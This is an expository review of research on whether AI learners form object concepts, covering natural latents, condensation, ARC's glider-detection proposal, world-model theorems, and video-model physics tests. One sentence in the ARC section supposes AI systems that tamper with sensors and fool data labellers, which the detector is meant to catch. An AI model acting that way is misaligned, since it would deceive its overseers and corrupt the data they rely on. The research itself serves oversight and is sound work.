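The trick in the proof also shows that the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. The translation could still be very long or very hard to find, and Wentworth and Lorell leave finding it to the people who need it. A model whose only latent is a raw camera frame satisfies the theorem's conditions. A chair's colour is a function of that frame, since anyone who can recognise a chair can tell its colour from the frame, but it would be odd to say that the model contains a chair.

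There is an informal reason to expect natural latents inside real learners. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, because every other variable that satisfies mediation determines it. A system that has to predict X₂ from X₁ through a narrow internal channel will therefore tend to send the natural latent through that channel and leave out the rest of X₁. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how the system works inside, which the theorem does not cover.

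### Two thousand coin tosses

Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure, in bits, how far a latent falls short of them. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once the latent is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one of the parts. If Bob's latent has a mediation error of ε₁ and Alice's has a redundancy error of at most ε₂ for each part, then knowing Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

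In a worked example, Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. She starts with no idea of the coin's bias, so every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches will have the same majority. With 1,000 tosses, "nearly fair" means within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 6%. The uncertainty in that range is up to one bit, so the average uncertainty should be roughly 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

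The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias has no mediation error. By the theorem, somebody who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority. Tracking the errors for the two batches separately reduces this bound to 0.058 bits.

The majority is easy to recover, but it is a poor natural latent because it leaves out most of the roughly 3.9 bits that the batches share under Carol's prior. If the first batch has 900 heads, Carol can expect about 900 in the next, but not if she knows only that most were heads. A finer summary of the first batch captures more of the shared information but is harder to recover from the second batch.

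| Summary of the first batch | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| Which side came up more often | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Proportion of heads, to within a tenth | 0.4 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Proportion of heads, to within a hundredth | 2.8 bits | almost none |

More tosses don't remove this trade-off. They make a coarse summary of the bias easier to recover, but the batches then share finer details of the bias that the summary misses.

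The exact bias has the opposite problem, since no finite number of tosses reveals it exactly. But each batch gives nearly the same estimate, so Wentworth and Lorell still describe such a bias as approximately natural. A looser, "stochastic" definition suits cases like this because it allows the latent some randomness that the data don't determine, but it gives weaker guarantees about translation. In the blog post version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. According to an update to the post, the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem is still open.

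### A chair from several sides

Suppose X₁ is a photograph of a chair from the front and X₂ is one from the back. Both show the chair's colour, height and position, so the natural latent includes these. A sticker on the back is part of the chair but not of the natural latent, because the front view gives no sign of it.

The latent also contains information that isn't about the chair. Both photographs show the same carpet and light from the same lamp, and if one camera took both, they may show the same speck of dust on the lens. Mediation requires the latent to include all of this shared information. Photographs taken in different rooms with different cameras would not share the lamp, the carpet or the dust, but they would still share the chair's colour and shape. Separating the chair from its surroundings therefore requires observations that vary in the right ways, and somebody has to decide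 which of them to compare.

The size of the parts matters too. Whole views of a chair work better than pixels, because a single pixel reveals very little about the chair and treating every pixel as a separate part would make the redundancy error large. Wentworth and Lorell similarly advise treating 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observations.

Sometimes there is no natural latent. An exact one exists only if both parts reveal some common fact with certainty and are independent given that fact. The ball and shadow whose Gaussian positions had a correlation of 0.8 don't meet these conditions. The ball's position makes some shadow positions more likely than others but rules none out, so there is no fact, however vague, that both positions always reveal. Only a constant satisfies redundancy, and a constant can't explain the correlation. Two very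 blurred photographs of a chair could have the same problem, so the lack of a natural latent doesn't mean there is no object behind the observations.

Fakes are a more serious difficulty. By the redundancy condition, a natural latent over camera frames is a function of the frames, so it has the same value for a real strawberry and a wax one that looks exactly like it from every side. The parts can be something other than frames, such as the states of molecules in the gas example. A natural latent over different pieces of the fruit's flesh could easily distinguish fruit from wax, but Alice and Bob would then have to agree about the probabilities of states that no camera records.

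### Where one thing ends

In *Three kinds of ontological foundations* (2025), Wentworth asks why a water bottle seems like a thing while its left half seems much less like one. Natural latents give a partial answer. Pieces of the left half share the bottle's material, colour and motion with pieces of the right half, so this latent gives no reason to draw the object's boundary at the middle.

The blog post *Referential Containment* proposes a more direct way to draw boundaries. It represents a physical system as a graph, with links between pieces of information that depend on each other, and recommends dividing the graph where this cuts the fewest links. Suppose a graph has two groups of five nodes, where each node is linked to every other node in its group and a single link joins the groups. Separating the groups cuts one link, while any other division cuts at least four. Similarly, separating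 a bottle from the table it stands on cuts fewer links than dividing the bottle in half, because the bottle's halves move together but the bottle can move without the table.

In the post's example, cutting an apple lets the halves move separately, so it becomes easier to think of them as two objects. Yet the halves rarely end up more than a few metres apart before somebody eats them, so some links remain. The post acknowledges that the boundaries depend on which links people choose to count. A rule that draws boundaries where there are the fewest links may also separate a loose thread from a jumper before it separates the jumper from a chair. Still, the rule gives some information about where an object's edges are, which the definition of a natural latent does not.

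Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with several overlapping latents at once. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with an information desk where a clerk keeps answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions together, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

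Suppose visitors ask about a strawberry and a bowl. Each answer needs 100 bits of its own, and both need the same 40 bits about the lighting. If one notebook holds everything, the clerk fetches 240 bits for any question. If each object has its own notebook that includes the lighting, the clerk fetches 140 bits for one question but 280 for both. If the lighting has a third notebook, the clerk fetches 140 bits for one question and 240 for both, which matches the better of the other two arrangements in each case. Kehrenberg's problem was that plain compression never gains anything by dividing the world into parts. Dividing helps here because visitors don't always need the whole description.

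Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same variables have latents that approximately correspond. But Demski notes that even an approximately perfect condensation isn't always possible, that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that the rules for fetching notebooks are hard to justify except by their results. In a follow-up, *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski points out that the theory, like that of natural latents, assumes the two agents already share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

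Wentworth's essay places such results in a larger programme. A theorem about translation is one reason to favour some concepts over others. Another would come from the environment, as when chaotic motion in a gas wipes out all information about its past except a few quantities such as temperature. A third would come from learners, if training tends to produce the same internal connections in all of them. Ideally, all three would support the same concepts, but this has not been shown. One commenter added that an account based on the environment still has to explain what makes something the same object over time.

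### Why two sensors fire together

Natural latents depend only on probabilities. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center proposed a method that also uses how a predictor computes its probabilities, and illustrated the method with gliders in the Game of Life.

Two sensors, A and B, monitor cells in the Game of Life that are 25 cells apart on a diagonal. A glider moves one cell along the diagonal every four steps, so it takes 100 steps to get from A to B. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps (0.001 × 0.001). Instead, this happens on 0.01% of steps, 100 times as often. Scientists who don't know the rules of the game suspect that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider. They train a predictor on the sensors' readings, and it reproduces the higher rate at which B fires 100 steps after A. Suppose it does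 so by filling a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and running the rules of the game for 1,000 steps.

To explain why this calculation produces the excess, the Center looks for a heuristic argument, which is a rough chain of estimates that treats things as independent until there is a reason not to. The crudest version treats all the cells as independent at every step, which gives estimates of 10% alive at the start, 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two. These estimates fall much too fast, because live cells cluster and some clusters last forever. More importantly, this version makes A and B independent, so it can't explain the excess.

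A better argument explains the pattern by a glider in the starting grid. The random starting grid has about a 0.004% chance of containing a glider's five live cells at any given position. Most of the grid is empty, so the glider's path is probably clear. If it is, the rules carry the glider through A and then, 100 steps later, through B. The pattern should therefore occur at about 0.004% of steps. This estimate is still less than half the true rate, partly because it ignores gliders that form later, but it is 40 times the rate expected by chance.

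The argument can also be used to test new cases. It relies on a glider appearing on the diagonal and nothing getting in its way. When B next fires 100 steps after A, a computer can check whether both of these happened in the predictor's grid. If they did, the argument applies and a glider was responsible. Nobody has to look at the five cells and understand what they are, which matters because nobody could do that for a network with trillions of parameters.

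### Other causes and special cases

A full explanation would list other ways for the pattern to occur. Both sensors might fire by coincidence, or an acorn, a small configuration that expands rapidly, might appear between them and set off both. An argument that included every such possibility couldn't pick out gliders.

Coincidences are easy to exclude, since they add nothing to the correlation between the sensors. To exclude acorns, the scientists can require an argument to explain some minimum share of the correlation in the training data, such as 99.9%. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of it and acorns for the other 0.01%. An argument that leaves out acorns passes, but it doesn't cover a new case that an acorn caused. The Center's rule is to flag a case as possibly not a glider if at least one passing argument doesn't cover it.

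Taken literally, the rule would flag every new case, because each has some feature that was rare in training, such as a particular combination of live cells far away. Someone could split the argument about gliders into one part for grids with that feature and one for grids without it, then drop the first part. The remaining argument would still pass but wouldn't cover the new case. The Center hoped to block such splits when the argument never uses the feature, but it hadn't worked out how to do so in general.

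Another problem is that the argument covers where gliders come from as well as how they travel. It assumes that the glider was already in the random starting grid, but a glider can also come from a glider gun, a large pattern that emits one glider after another. If a gun forms and sends a glider through both sensors, most people would say a glider caused the sensor readings, but the rule would flag them. The scientists would have an anomaly detector instead of the glider detector they wanted. They could add guns to the training data, but guns might exist only in worlds with AI systems that can also tamper with the sensors and fool whoever labels the data.

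The Center proposes looking for the latest common cause of the two readings. The gun and the glider are both common causes of A and B firing, but the glider comes later in the chain. To find the latest common cause, the scientists would consider only arguments that explain both the correlation in training and, in the new case, why A fired and why B fired. They would flag the new case if any such argument failed to explain why A and B fired together.

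Suppose a glider from a gun passes through both sensors. An argument that explains the correlation in training needs the step "a glider that passes through A and meets no debris will reach B". An argument that explains why B fired this time has to show that a glider passed through A and met no debris. Together these explain the pattern, so the rule should accept the case wherever the glider came from. If one glider sets off A and a different one sets off B, an argument can explain each firing separately, so the rule should reject the case. It should also reject a case where the glider crashes after A, even if a new one forms nearby and reaches B.

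This is the most promising part of the proposal, because it separates an object from its history, but it is also the least developed. A correlation is normally a property of many cases, so the method needs a definition of what it means for an argument to explain a correlation in a single case. The Center thought it could give one for one type of heuristic argument but didn't know how far the idea would extend.

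### Real strawberries and perfect copies

The Center wanted the method to work for Yudkowsky's strawberry as well. People tend to observe a strawberry's shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and taste together. An AI's physical model can explain why if it starts by assuming that the world contains fruit with all these properties, that objects mostly keep their properties over time, and that the properties produce the observations. To check whether a plan would put a strawberry on a plate, people would ask whether it leads to the usual observations for the usual reason. They might require arguments to explain 99.9999% of the correlation among these observations.

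An imitation strawberry made in a laboratory would then fail, even if it looked and tasted right. An argument can explain nearly all the strawberries in the training data without including the fact that people sometimes make imitations, if few imitations in the data passed all the tests.

The method would also reject an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry, because the copy's properties occur together as a result of a copying machine, not how strawberries grow. The Center's post says that this looked like a bug at first but now seems right. It compares the case to a person who asks an AI to move them to another place and wouldn't want it to kill them and put a perfect copy there. The comparison is persuasive for people, but less so for fruit. The method even rejects a berry from a plant grown from a synthetic copy of a strawberry's genome, though most gardeners would call that berry a strawberry.

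A strawberry that a robot picks from a field should count, but if no robot picked fruit in the training data, whether it counts depends on the unfinished work on the latest common cause. If the robot smashes the berry and carefully rebuilds it, the answer depends on exactly how people specify the observations.

### What each method needs from the learner

| | Natural latents | Explaining a correlation |
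|---|---|---|
| What the learner must provide | accurate probabilities for the chosen parts | a calculation that a computer can trace |
| What people must provide | a division of the data into parts | a correlation that the object mostly causes, and a way to find arguments |
| A fake that gives identical frames | same value as the real thing | can tell them apart if the predictor models the difference |
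| An atom-for-atom copy | same value as the original | not the same kind of thing |

Wentworth and Lorell assume less about the model, so their result applies to a wider range of models, including ones that nobody can inspect. But it requires each part of the data to reveal the object, and the two sensors in the Game of Life don't meet that condition. A fires on 0.1% of steps and the full pattern occurs on 0.01%, so when A fires, B follows only about 10% of the time. Neither reading alone shows that a glider is there, so "glider" is a poor natural latent over the pair. The Alignment Research Center's method can still use the pair because it finds the glider in the predictor's grid rather than in the readings.

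But this works only if the model contains a grid to search. A predictor that had only memorised how often B follows A would reproduce the excess without any gliders, and the best explanation of its output would be the memorised number. The Center's method finds what causes the correlation inside the model, and that cause corresponds to the object only if the model works roughly as the world does.

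### Whether shared data explains the agreement

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that different learners arrive at similar concepts. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it might refer to. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar representations. Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis take this as a sign that the structure of the world leads learners to certain concepts.

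In *An ontology of representations*, Margot Stakenborg accepts the theorems and the similarity between networks but explains the similarity more simply. Networks learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras designed around human eyesight, and from text about things that matter to people. If two networks both represent chairs, it may be because people photograph chairs and write about them. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them. Stakenborg suspects that a network trained on very different data, such as simulations of quantum physics, might have concepts that don't correspond to everyday objects.

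Stakenborg also questions the gas example. To get from molecules to temperature, physicists have to choose which details to average over, and the motion of the molecules alone doesn't determine that choice. This weakens the claim that any observer would arrive at the same variables, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which takes the division into parts as given.

The criticism may not matter much for a household robot, because its cameras will record chairs and strawberries at a human scale. It may well develop human-like concepts of them for the reason Stakenborg gives. But developers can change what they train on, so the criticism matters more to anyone who treats the agreement as a guarantee.

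A commenter on the essay replied with experiments on networks that learn which things tend to occur close together in a sequence. A network that could memorise its texts reached 97% accuracy in training, but nothing it learned carried over to new material. Another network of the same design, given too much text to memorise, reached only about 43% but sorted unseen novels into coherent groups. This suggests that convergence isn't automatic, which supports Stakenborg. But shuffling the order of events removed 95% of the signal, so the network had learned something about sequence and not just which words were common. The same approach also worked on gene activity, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.53 for a standard measure of similarity. This shows that one method can find structure in two unrelated fields, but not that networks trained on unrelated data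 would find the same objects.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that the similarity comes from the learners as much as from their data. Its example is a game on a board of 36 squares, each black or white, in which an agent can flip one square at a time. One agent scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a white rim around a black middle. If both have limited memory, the first will probably learn to represent the two halves and the second the rim and the middle, although they see the same board through the same sensors. One commenter answered that if both agents played on a single board, each would have to learn the other's regions to predict the other's moves.

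A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis replied that weak or specialised agents may use only some of the natural concepts, but that highly capable agents with general goals should come to use nearly all of them. An agent could in principle reason correctly about every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. Using badly chosen concepts would take much less, but would give wrong answers. An agent has to use the natural concepts to reach correct answers with little computation.

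According to the same reply, sensors needn't limit concepts forever. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves but now have useful concepts of both. William Herschel discovered infrared in 1800 by placing thermometers beyond the red end of a spectrum and finding that they warmed up. A network that only receives recorded video can't do experiments like this.

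## What acting adds to watching

A single push can settle some questions that watching leaves open.

### Two blocks and one push

Suppose a video shows two blocks a few centimetres apart on a table. Now and then both slide 10 centimetres to the left or back to the right, always together. In model A, both blocks are glued to one strip of clear plastic, and a motor hidden under the table drags the left block, which pulls the right one along. In model B, there is no strip, and the motor drags each block with a separate magnet. The two models assign the same probability as each other to every frame, so their scores stay equal however long the video runs.

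Once the motor is off, somebody pushes the left block 10 centimetres to the left. The right block follows if model A is correct and stays where it is if model B is correct.

In both models, P(right moved | left moved) = 1, since the right block has moved whenever the left block has moved in the video. The models differ in P(right moved | do(left moved)), where "do" means that something outside the system forces the change, which is called an intervention. With the motor off, this probability is 1 in model A and 0 in model B. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem that observations alone are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions.

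Footage of other people's pushes can help, but only if the pushes don't depend on the motor. Suppose a child always pushes the left block just as the motor starts. Both blocks then move after every push in the recording, and a predictor trained on it will expect a push to move both, even if nothing joins them. An agent that tosses a coin to decide when to push avoids this mistake, because the motor can't influence the coin. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason.

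In the earlier example of two balls on parallel tracks, a model with the rotated latents u and v can predict the result of any push as accurately as a model with one latent per ball, so predicting pushes accurately doesn't determine which latents a model learns. But a push often moves only one ball, and Ahuja and colleagues' theorem requires changes to a single latent to recover the latents one by one. An agent that can push things can cause such changes instead of waiting for them.

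### Learning about space by moving

*From Action to Abstraction* (Vicarious, 2018) recounts Henri Poincaré's argument in *Science and Hypothesis* that a motionless being would never acquire the concept of three-dimensional space. He reasoned that an agent can undo some changes in its observations by moving. If a strawberry moves a metre away, the agent can get the old view back by walking a metre towards it. If the strawberry turns from green to red, no movement will bring the old view back. The changes that movement can undo are changes of place, and a motionless being couldn't pick them out in this way. The same step cancels the same displacement whether the object is a strawberry or a chair, so an agent can learn about space from the movements that cancel changes, whatever the space contains.

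*Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2019) tested a version of this idea in simulation. One of the agents was an arm with three segments that moved a small camera around a room full of random objects. Its network received the current frame and the current and next motor settings, and had to predict the next frame. As an intermediate step, it converted each set of motor settings into three numbers, h. The researchers trained the network only to predict the next frame, then checked whether h had come to encode the camera's position.

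If two postures put the camera in the same place, they give the same frame whatever is in the room. A network might therefore learn to give both postures the same h, because it could then use what it has seen from one to predict the view from the other. Distances are harder to learn, but if the whole room shifts by 10 centimetres, the camera can get its old views back by shifting 10 centimetres too. The network can then learn that two movements in different parts of the arm's reach cover the same distance, because they produce the same change of view.

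The researchers varied when the room moved, and ran each condition 50 times, both with the arm and in a simpler grid world.

| When the room moved | Prediction of the next frame | What h captured |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two frames of a pair | poor | no spatial structure in the grid world, a rough map with the arm |
| Never | good | which positions are close together |
| Only between one pair and the next | good | which positions are close together, and relative distances |

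The agents moved in all three of Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's conditions, so the experiment shows that the world has to stay still while an agent moves. It doesn't show that a passive learner must fail, although they compare the first condition to the data that a passive learner usually gets. The representation also covers only the camera's position, and they leave the positions of objects to later work.

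Day and colleagues' network learned to estimate depth from video. This isn't a counterexample to Poincaré, because the network also received the camera's motion as an input and so wasn't in the position of a motionless being.

Vicarious, an AI company, tested whether acting helps an agent learn the concept of being inside a container. Its agents lived in a grid world and saw only the nine squares around them. One learned to check for a wall on its right, then for a wall on its left, and to signal "contained" if it found both. Such agents were clearly better at detecting containment than an image-recognition network that saw the whole grid at once. The network did better than the agents in some cases involving shapes and spatial relations, and worse in others. The two systems differed in much more than the ability to act, so this is only weak evidence that acting itself helps.

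### What a robust agent must know

An agent seems to need some knowledge of causes to keep making good decisions when somebody interferes with its environment. Richens and Everitt proved a version of this. They describe the environment as a set of variables, with arrows showing which ones directly affect which. The set must include every common cause of its members. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on the environment.

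Somebody then changes the environment by local interventions, which alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The agent knows which change they made. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables its utility depends on, and that the best decision isn't the same in every environment.

Under these assumptions, the agent's optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the arrows and probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects its utility. This holds for almost all such environments, except those where the numbers cancel exactly. If the agent's expected utility can be up to δ below the best possible, its decisions determine an approximate model. The model's error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may leave out weak causal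 links.

The proof uses the points where the best decision changes. Suppose an agent has to guess whether the right-hand block will end up on the left side of the table, where the motor takes it 60% of the time. Somebody announces that they will put the left-hand block on the left side with probability q, and on the right side otherwise. If the blocks are glued together, the best guess changes from "no" to "yes" as q passes 50%, but if they aren't, it is "yes" for every q. So anyone who sees an agent guess well at every q can work out whether the blocks are glued.

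The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn such a model. If the training data fit both the glue and the motor, the agent can't become robust to pushes without a further assumption that favours one of them. The theorem also applies only to an agent that can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have to know some of the causal structure, but less of it.

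### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

A robot that picks strawberries affects its environment, so the first theorem doesn't cover it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem for agents like this in *General agents contain world models*. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent always observes the current state and has at least two actions, it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, and the environment's rules never change. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

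Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n = 101 and at most about 0.007 when n = 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

Researchers extract the model by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot's push moves a heavy block 70% of the time, and the researchers want to find this number. They give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways, each involving 100 pushes. If its first action is "left", it must move the block at most k times. If its first action is "right", it must move the block more than k times. A competent robot starts with "right" when k = 50 and with "left" when k = 90. An ideal robot switches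 at k = 70, which gives an estimate of 70/100. A less than ideal robot may choose wrongly when the two options are almost equally likely to succeed, so its switching point is less exact. The researchers need only the first action each time, and they repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

Richens and colleagues tested this on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the extracted model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle longer goals. They also proved that the result requires planning ahead. If an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in the next step, its choices give no information about the probabilities.

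Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaced the requirement on the agent's performance on every goal with one on its average performance.

### Tables of states without objects

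Neither of the two original theorems shows that the model is divided into objects. Suppose two balls can each be in 10 positions, so their world has 100 states. The model that Richens and colleagues extract is a table of the probabilities of moving between these states. Nothing in the table stands for either ball, and it would be just as accurate if somebody numbered the states in a random order. Richens and Everitt's causal model does have separate variables, but the theorem's assumptions already include them.

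For the same reason, neither model contains anything beyond the assumed variables. If the states record only where the strawberries are, the extracted table contains nothing about their cells or atoms, however much the agent knows about them. The extraction also needs goals that refer to particular states. To find out how often a robot's grip gets a strawberry onto a plate, researchers need a robot that already interprets "strawberry on the plate" correctly, which they can't assume if they are still trying to find where its model represents a strawberry.

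A robot with a camera has a harder problem because it observes frames, not states. Nayebi points out that different hidden dynamics can lead to the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given length. In Cifuentes's extreme case, where all states look alike, nobody can recover the transitions from the agent's choices. Nayebi proves that a good agent's memory must still distinguish between histories that call for opposite, confident bets about future observations. But this guarantees only a model of what the camera will show after various actions. So acting doesn't help the agent tell a plastic strawberry from a real one if no action would reveal the difference.

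Knowing the probability of each next state after each action still leaves some causal questions open. Richens and colleagues note that these transition probabilities don't determine which of two simultaneous events causes the other, such as whether a ball's movement causes its shadow's movement or the reverse. Nayebi adds that they don't determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a block moves half the time when somebody pushes it and half the time when nobody does. Those probabilities are the same whether the push never changes what would have happened or always reverses it.

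### Virtual pushes in a video model

Another way to look for objects is to have a trained video model predict what would move if somebody pushed a single point. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) built SpelkeNet, named after Elizabeth Spelke, to do this in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*. They count a group of pixels as an object if the pixels reliably move together when pushed. They trained SpelkeNet on about 7,000 hours of video without object labels.

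To find the object at some point in a still image, the researchers give SpelkeNet the image and a small motion at that point, and tell it that the camera is still. Without that information, the model could attribute the motion to a moving camera, which would shift the whole picture, much as the hidden motor shifts both blocks. SpelkeNet then fills in the motion everywhere else. The researchers repeat this for eight directions, with three random completions each because a push can have several plausible results. Pulling a person's hand, for example, may move only the hand or the whole person. An older method that makes only one prediction blurs the two outcomes.

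Each pixel's score is the dot product of the push and the pixel's predicted motion, averaged over all the runs. Suppose the push moves a cup's handle 10 pixels to the right. If the model predicts that the rim will move 9 pixels the same way, the rim scores 90 in that run, while the table scores 0. A second cup that drifts right in some runs and left in others averages close to 0. The pixels that score above a threshold make up the object.

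The researchers tested the method on 500 images with outlines of movable objects. They measured the overlap between each predicted outline and the correct one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. SpelkeNet scored 0.68 when given a point on each object. SAM2, a leading model that learned from human annotations, scored 0.62, partly because it often picks out things like a logo on a bottle, which can't move separately. When the models had to find all the objects without points, SAM2 had the better overlap, 0.68 against 0.57, but it produced many more outlines that matched no object.

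Pushing the bottom object in a stack makes SpelkeNet's outline include everything that object supports, so it would mistakenly treat a bowl with a strawberry in it as one object. In *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate the two by comparing pushes. For each pair of objects, they estimate the probability that one moves when the other does. A push on the bowl should move the strawberry, but a push on the strawberry may leave the bowl in place. Repeated pushes also helped, raising the overlap from 0.59 with one push to 0.68 with eight. When they applied the method to parts that can move separately, such as the lid of a laptop, the overlap was only 0.41, though the best earlier method scored 0.29.

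The method doesn't need a huge or carefully chosen set of videos. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a related model on 868 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by young children. The model is given one frame and a tenth of the next, and fills in the rest. To simulate pushing an object, the researchers move one small patch of it in the second frame. On the same 500-image test, the model rivalled some systems trained on labelled objects, though it did slightly worse than SAM2. A version trained on 132 hours of one child's video did about as well on most tasks. *Ψ-0.6* (2026) extends the approach to answering questions, by changing a scene, predicting the consequences and reading the answer from the prediction.

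None of these models learned by pushing anything. A virtual push is information that researchers give to a predictor, which then fills in the motions that usually go with it in video. Aw and colleagues call this approximate causal inference, on the grounds that pixels move together because they belong to the same object. That works well for cups, because people in videos pick them up one at a time. It would work less well for suitcases if the training videos mostly showed them on conveyor belts, where one belt moves many together. A model that had learned only from the video of the two blocks would predict that a push on one moves both, whether or not they were glued. Virtual pushes therefore show what a model treats as an object, but somebody has to push a real block to learn whether the model is right.

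## What experiments on trained networks show

If a network has learned that objects still exist while hidden, its prediction error should rise when an object goes behind a screen and never comes out. Researchers can measure this error without looking inside the network. In other experiments, they read the network's internal activity, or train it further on a new task to see what it carries over.

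### Surprise at impossible videos

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, an earlier version of V-JEPA 2 that also predicts features instead of pixels. The model was given the start of a clip and predicted the features of the next frames. The researchers measured surprise as the distance between the predicted and actual features. They compared the model's surprise on pairs of clips that were identical except that one contained an impossible event. The model passed if its surprise was greater for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

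V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple rendered scenes, but only 66% on the GRASP benchmark and 62% on the InfLevel benchmark. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels instead of features, did little better than networks with random weights. This suggests that a network learns more about objects by predicting learned features than by predicting pixels, although the two models also trained on different videos.

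Garrido and colleagues then compared five smaller V-JEPA networks with 20 untrained ones. On IntPhys, the trained networks scored about 86% on both permanence and continuity, and the untrained ones about 51%. On GRASP, the trained networks did better than the untrained ones on permanence and continuity, but not significantly better on solidity or collisions. Spelke's continuity principle for infants includes solidity, so the networks seem to have learned only part of it.

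Even 128 hours of video was enough for above-chance scores on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues take their results as evidence that a system can learn such principles without having them built in. These are best-case scores, though, because the researchers chose the number of past frames that gave the highest score for each model and principle.

Results were much worse on a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which uses realistic scenes from a game engine. In every scene, something hides the object for a while or the camera turns away from it. Each scene comes in four versions. In one example, a ball rolls down a path and should change course if there is a brick in the way, but carry on if there isn't. The same motion is possible in one version and impossible in another, so a model can't pass by preferring one kind of motion.

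V-JEPA's score fell from 98% on the original IntPhys to 54% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2 did best of the models tested, with 57.5%, while people scored 96.4%. Even these scores overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run.

### A better score without a better memory

The original IntPhys may not measure permanence very well either. The V-JEPA 2 predictor that lost track of a hidden ball within 0.3 seconds in Xie and Alanwar's main experiment scores 84.2% on IntPhys. To find out what that score reflects, Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor for 3,000 more steps on three versions of simple rendered scenes. Objects moved normally in one version, and nothing moved in another. In the third, every object appeared at a random place in each frame, so there was nothing to keep track of.

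| Extra training | Scenes where the predictor keeps a moving ball 1.07 seconds after it is hidden | IntPhys score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 84.2% |
| Objects move normally | 88% | 94.3% |
| Objects never move | 18% | 93.8% |
| Objects jump to random places | 58% | 88.7% |

Training on scenes where nothing persists still raised the IntPhys score by 4.5 points. Xie and Alanwar attribute this part of the gain to the model getting used to rendered scenes. The predictor trained on motionless scenes scored almost as well as the one trained on normal motion, yet it usually lost track of a moving ball. The ranking of the three versions also changed when the researchers scored surprise differently. So a high IntPhys score is weak evidence that one of these models has learned object permanence.

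Xie and Alanwar's own test has a similar weakness. It used the same rendering program as the extra training, and 58% is high for a predictor trained on objects without continuous paths. They acknowledge that the test can't fully separate learned persistence from familiarity with the scenes or a tendency to copy what was last visible.

None of the three versions taught the predictor to keep a ball inside a closed box. After training on boxes, it kept the ball in every scene for up to 2.9 seconds, but it had learned a crude rule. In a test without a box, it still filled in the ball in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap, even though it could see at the end of the clip that the ball had gone.

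Two kinds of training on real video had different effects on permanence and continuity. After further training of the original kind, the smallest V-JEPA 2 model kept a hidden moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but after about a second it kept a hidden stationary ball in only 15% to 37% of scenes. After training on a different mixture, which sometimes hid part of the picture from some moment until the end of the clip, the model kept a stationary ball to the end of the test but usually predicted that a moving ball had stopped where it was last visible.

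If the model had learned a general rule that hidden things persist, it should have kept the ball in both cases. Instead, what it learned depended on which parts of the training videos were hidden. This is evidence against the idea that prediction alone leads a network to learn small patterns it can reuse everywhere, but it comes from one family of models and one kind of rendered scene.

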